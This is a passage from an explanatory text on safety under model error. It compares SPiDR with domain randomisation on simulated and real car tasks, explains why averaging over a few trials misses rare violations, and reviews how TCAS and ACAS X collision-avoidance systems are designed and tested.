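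The penalty can also miss an error that all the simulators share. If none of them models ice, their predictions for an icy floor match and the penalty there is zero. The guarantee for the variance estimate assumes that the real system is close to the simulated ones. An experiment with a simulated version of the car tested this assumption by introducing a structural error. The training simulators used a simple steering model, while the test simulator added tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. SPiDR was the only method that met the limit. Ordinary domain randomisation remained unsafe even with the range of throttle settings widened from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

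The car was one of six simulated tasks in which the test system differed from every training system. Some of the others came from the suite that Mankowitz and colleagues used. Domain-randomised policies and policies trained only in the original simulator broke the limits in these tests. Mankowitz and colleagues had also found that ordinary constrained policies break limits in changed systems. SPiDR met the limits in all six tasks, even though the changes lay outside the training range, and RAMU performed about as well as SPiDR on the tasks from that suite.

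As and colleagues also tried a fixed margin on the real car by training with stricter limits of 7.5 and 0. The real cost fell but stayed above the actual limit. With a limit of 0, the training algorithm could not find a policy that met the limit even in simulation. That failure is solver error, so the result does not show that a fixed margin would have been too small if the trained policy had met the stricter limit in simulation.

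### What an average over a few trials can miss

All these experiments use average costs, which can hide rare but severe violations. Suppose a robot is allowed to spend up to 10 per cent of its steps in unsafe states. Under its policy, each run has a 10 per cent chance of being spent entirely in unsafe states and is otherwise entirely safe. The policy meets the limit on average, but there is a 59 per cent chance that five trials include no unsafe run, and a 35 per cent chance that ten include none.

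If a robot completes ten trials without falling, the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit on its probability of falling is still 26 per cent. After only five trials without a fall, the limit is 45 per cent. Mankowitz et al., Sun et al. and As et al. repeated the training five times, which shows how much results vary between training runs but does not replace many trials of the final policy.

Mankowitz and colleagues partly avoid the problem by setting negative excesses to zero before averaging over the test systems, so a low cost with one pole mass cannot cancel a high cost with another. But within one test system, safe runs can still offset dangerous ones, as an expected-cost constraint allows.

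### Aircraft collision avoidance

Mid-air collisions between jet airliners happen about once in 650 million flight hours, which is too rare to measure by averaging over a few trials. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reviews how engineers test systems against such rare events. Airliners carry TCAS, which uses hand-written rules to tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a policy computed from an MDP.

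In the version of this MDP for vertical manoeuvres, the state is the difference in altitude, both vertical speeds, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The other aircraft's acceleration is random with mean zero. The pilot responds to advice after a geometrically distributed delay, so the chance of a response is the same at every step. Dynamic programming works backwards from the moment of possible collision and stores the value of each piece of advice in each state. During flight, ACAS X averages these values over its belief about the current state and gives the advice with the highest average.

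This calculation gives collisions a large penalty and alerts a small one, but it sets no limit on the probability of a collision. The designers therefore had to check the collision risk afterwards, adjust the policy and test it again, a process that took 15 months.

The older system shows how much the pilot's behaviour matters. TCAS assumes that pilots respond after five seconds and then accelerate vertically at a constant rate. In simulations, it divides the risk of a collision by about 8 if one aircraft has it, and by about 62 if both have it and both crews follow its advice. Suppose each crew independently ignores the advice in one encounter out of ten, and an aircraft whose crew does so is no safer than one without TCAS. The risk ratio, which is the risk with the system divided by the risk without it, is then

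0.81/62 + 0.18/8 + 0.01 = 0.046.

This is a reduction by a factor of about 22 instead of 62, so the collision risk is almost three times what it would be if every crew complied. The calculation may be too optimistic, because a crew can also move against the advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed an air traffic controller whose instructions conflicted with TCAS. Current procedures give TCAS advice priority. Pilots who follow them behave more as the model assumes, which reduces the model error by changing the true system.

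ACAS X allows for slow pilots but not for pilots who never respond. If its modelled delay averaged five seconds and pilots had one chance to respond each second, the probability that a pilot had not responded would be 11 per cent after ten seconds and only 0.1 per cent after thirty. A crew that refuses the advice is therefore almost impossible in the model, though it can happen in reality. Katz and colleagues do not report how much such behaviour would raise the collision risk with ACAS X, so the TCAS figures are only a rough guide.

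The designers test ACAS X with a different model from the one used for planning. They simulate encounters using statistical models of aircraft movement that researchers fitted to nine months of radar data from much of the continental United States. These models include patterns that the planner's random accelerations leave out, such as aircraft tending to fly faster at higher altitudes. Wang and colleagues point out that the value of a simulated test depends on how independent the simulator is from the system under test and whether it covers the conditions of real use. The radar data make the simulated aircraft movements more independent of the planner's model, but not necessarily the simulated pilot responses.

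*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), which searches for the most likely ways a collision-avoidance system can fail, has a similar limitation. Its simulated pilots flew randomly chosen manoeuvres until they received advice, but their responses to that advice did not vary randomly. The paper leaves this variation to future work.

If the probability of a near-collision is one in a billion, an ordinary simulation needs billions of encounters to estimate it. Engineers reduce this number by simulating dangerous encounters more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. The correction uses the probabilities in the encounter model, so if those are too low for dangerous encounters, the estimated risk will be too low.

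Flight tests can reveal errors in the simulations, but they cannot measure such small risks. The team developing the airliner version of ACAS X flew 279 planned encounters, all arranged so that the aircraft stayed safely apart. These tests exposed several problems and helped the team correct its simulation tools. Another nine months of ordinary flights led to changes in the alerts and in the tracking of other aircraft.

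Errors in the estimated collision risk take a long time to detect, even when a collision avoidance system is used worldwide. Jet airliners fly about 75 million hours a year, and at the current rate there is about one mid-air collision every nine years. If a change to the system doubled that rate, detecting the increase could take decades. Regulators also collect the reports that aircraft broadcast automatically whenever the system tells a pilot to manoeuvre, because these events are far more common than collisions. Such reports helped to show that TCAS was raising too many unnecessary alerts in busy airspace, where traffic had changed since its designers chose their assumptions for the 1990s.
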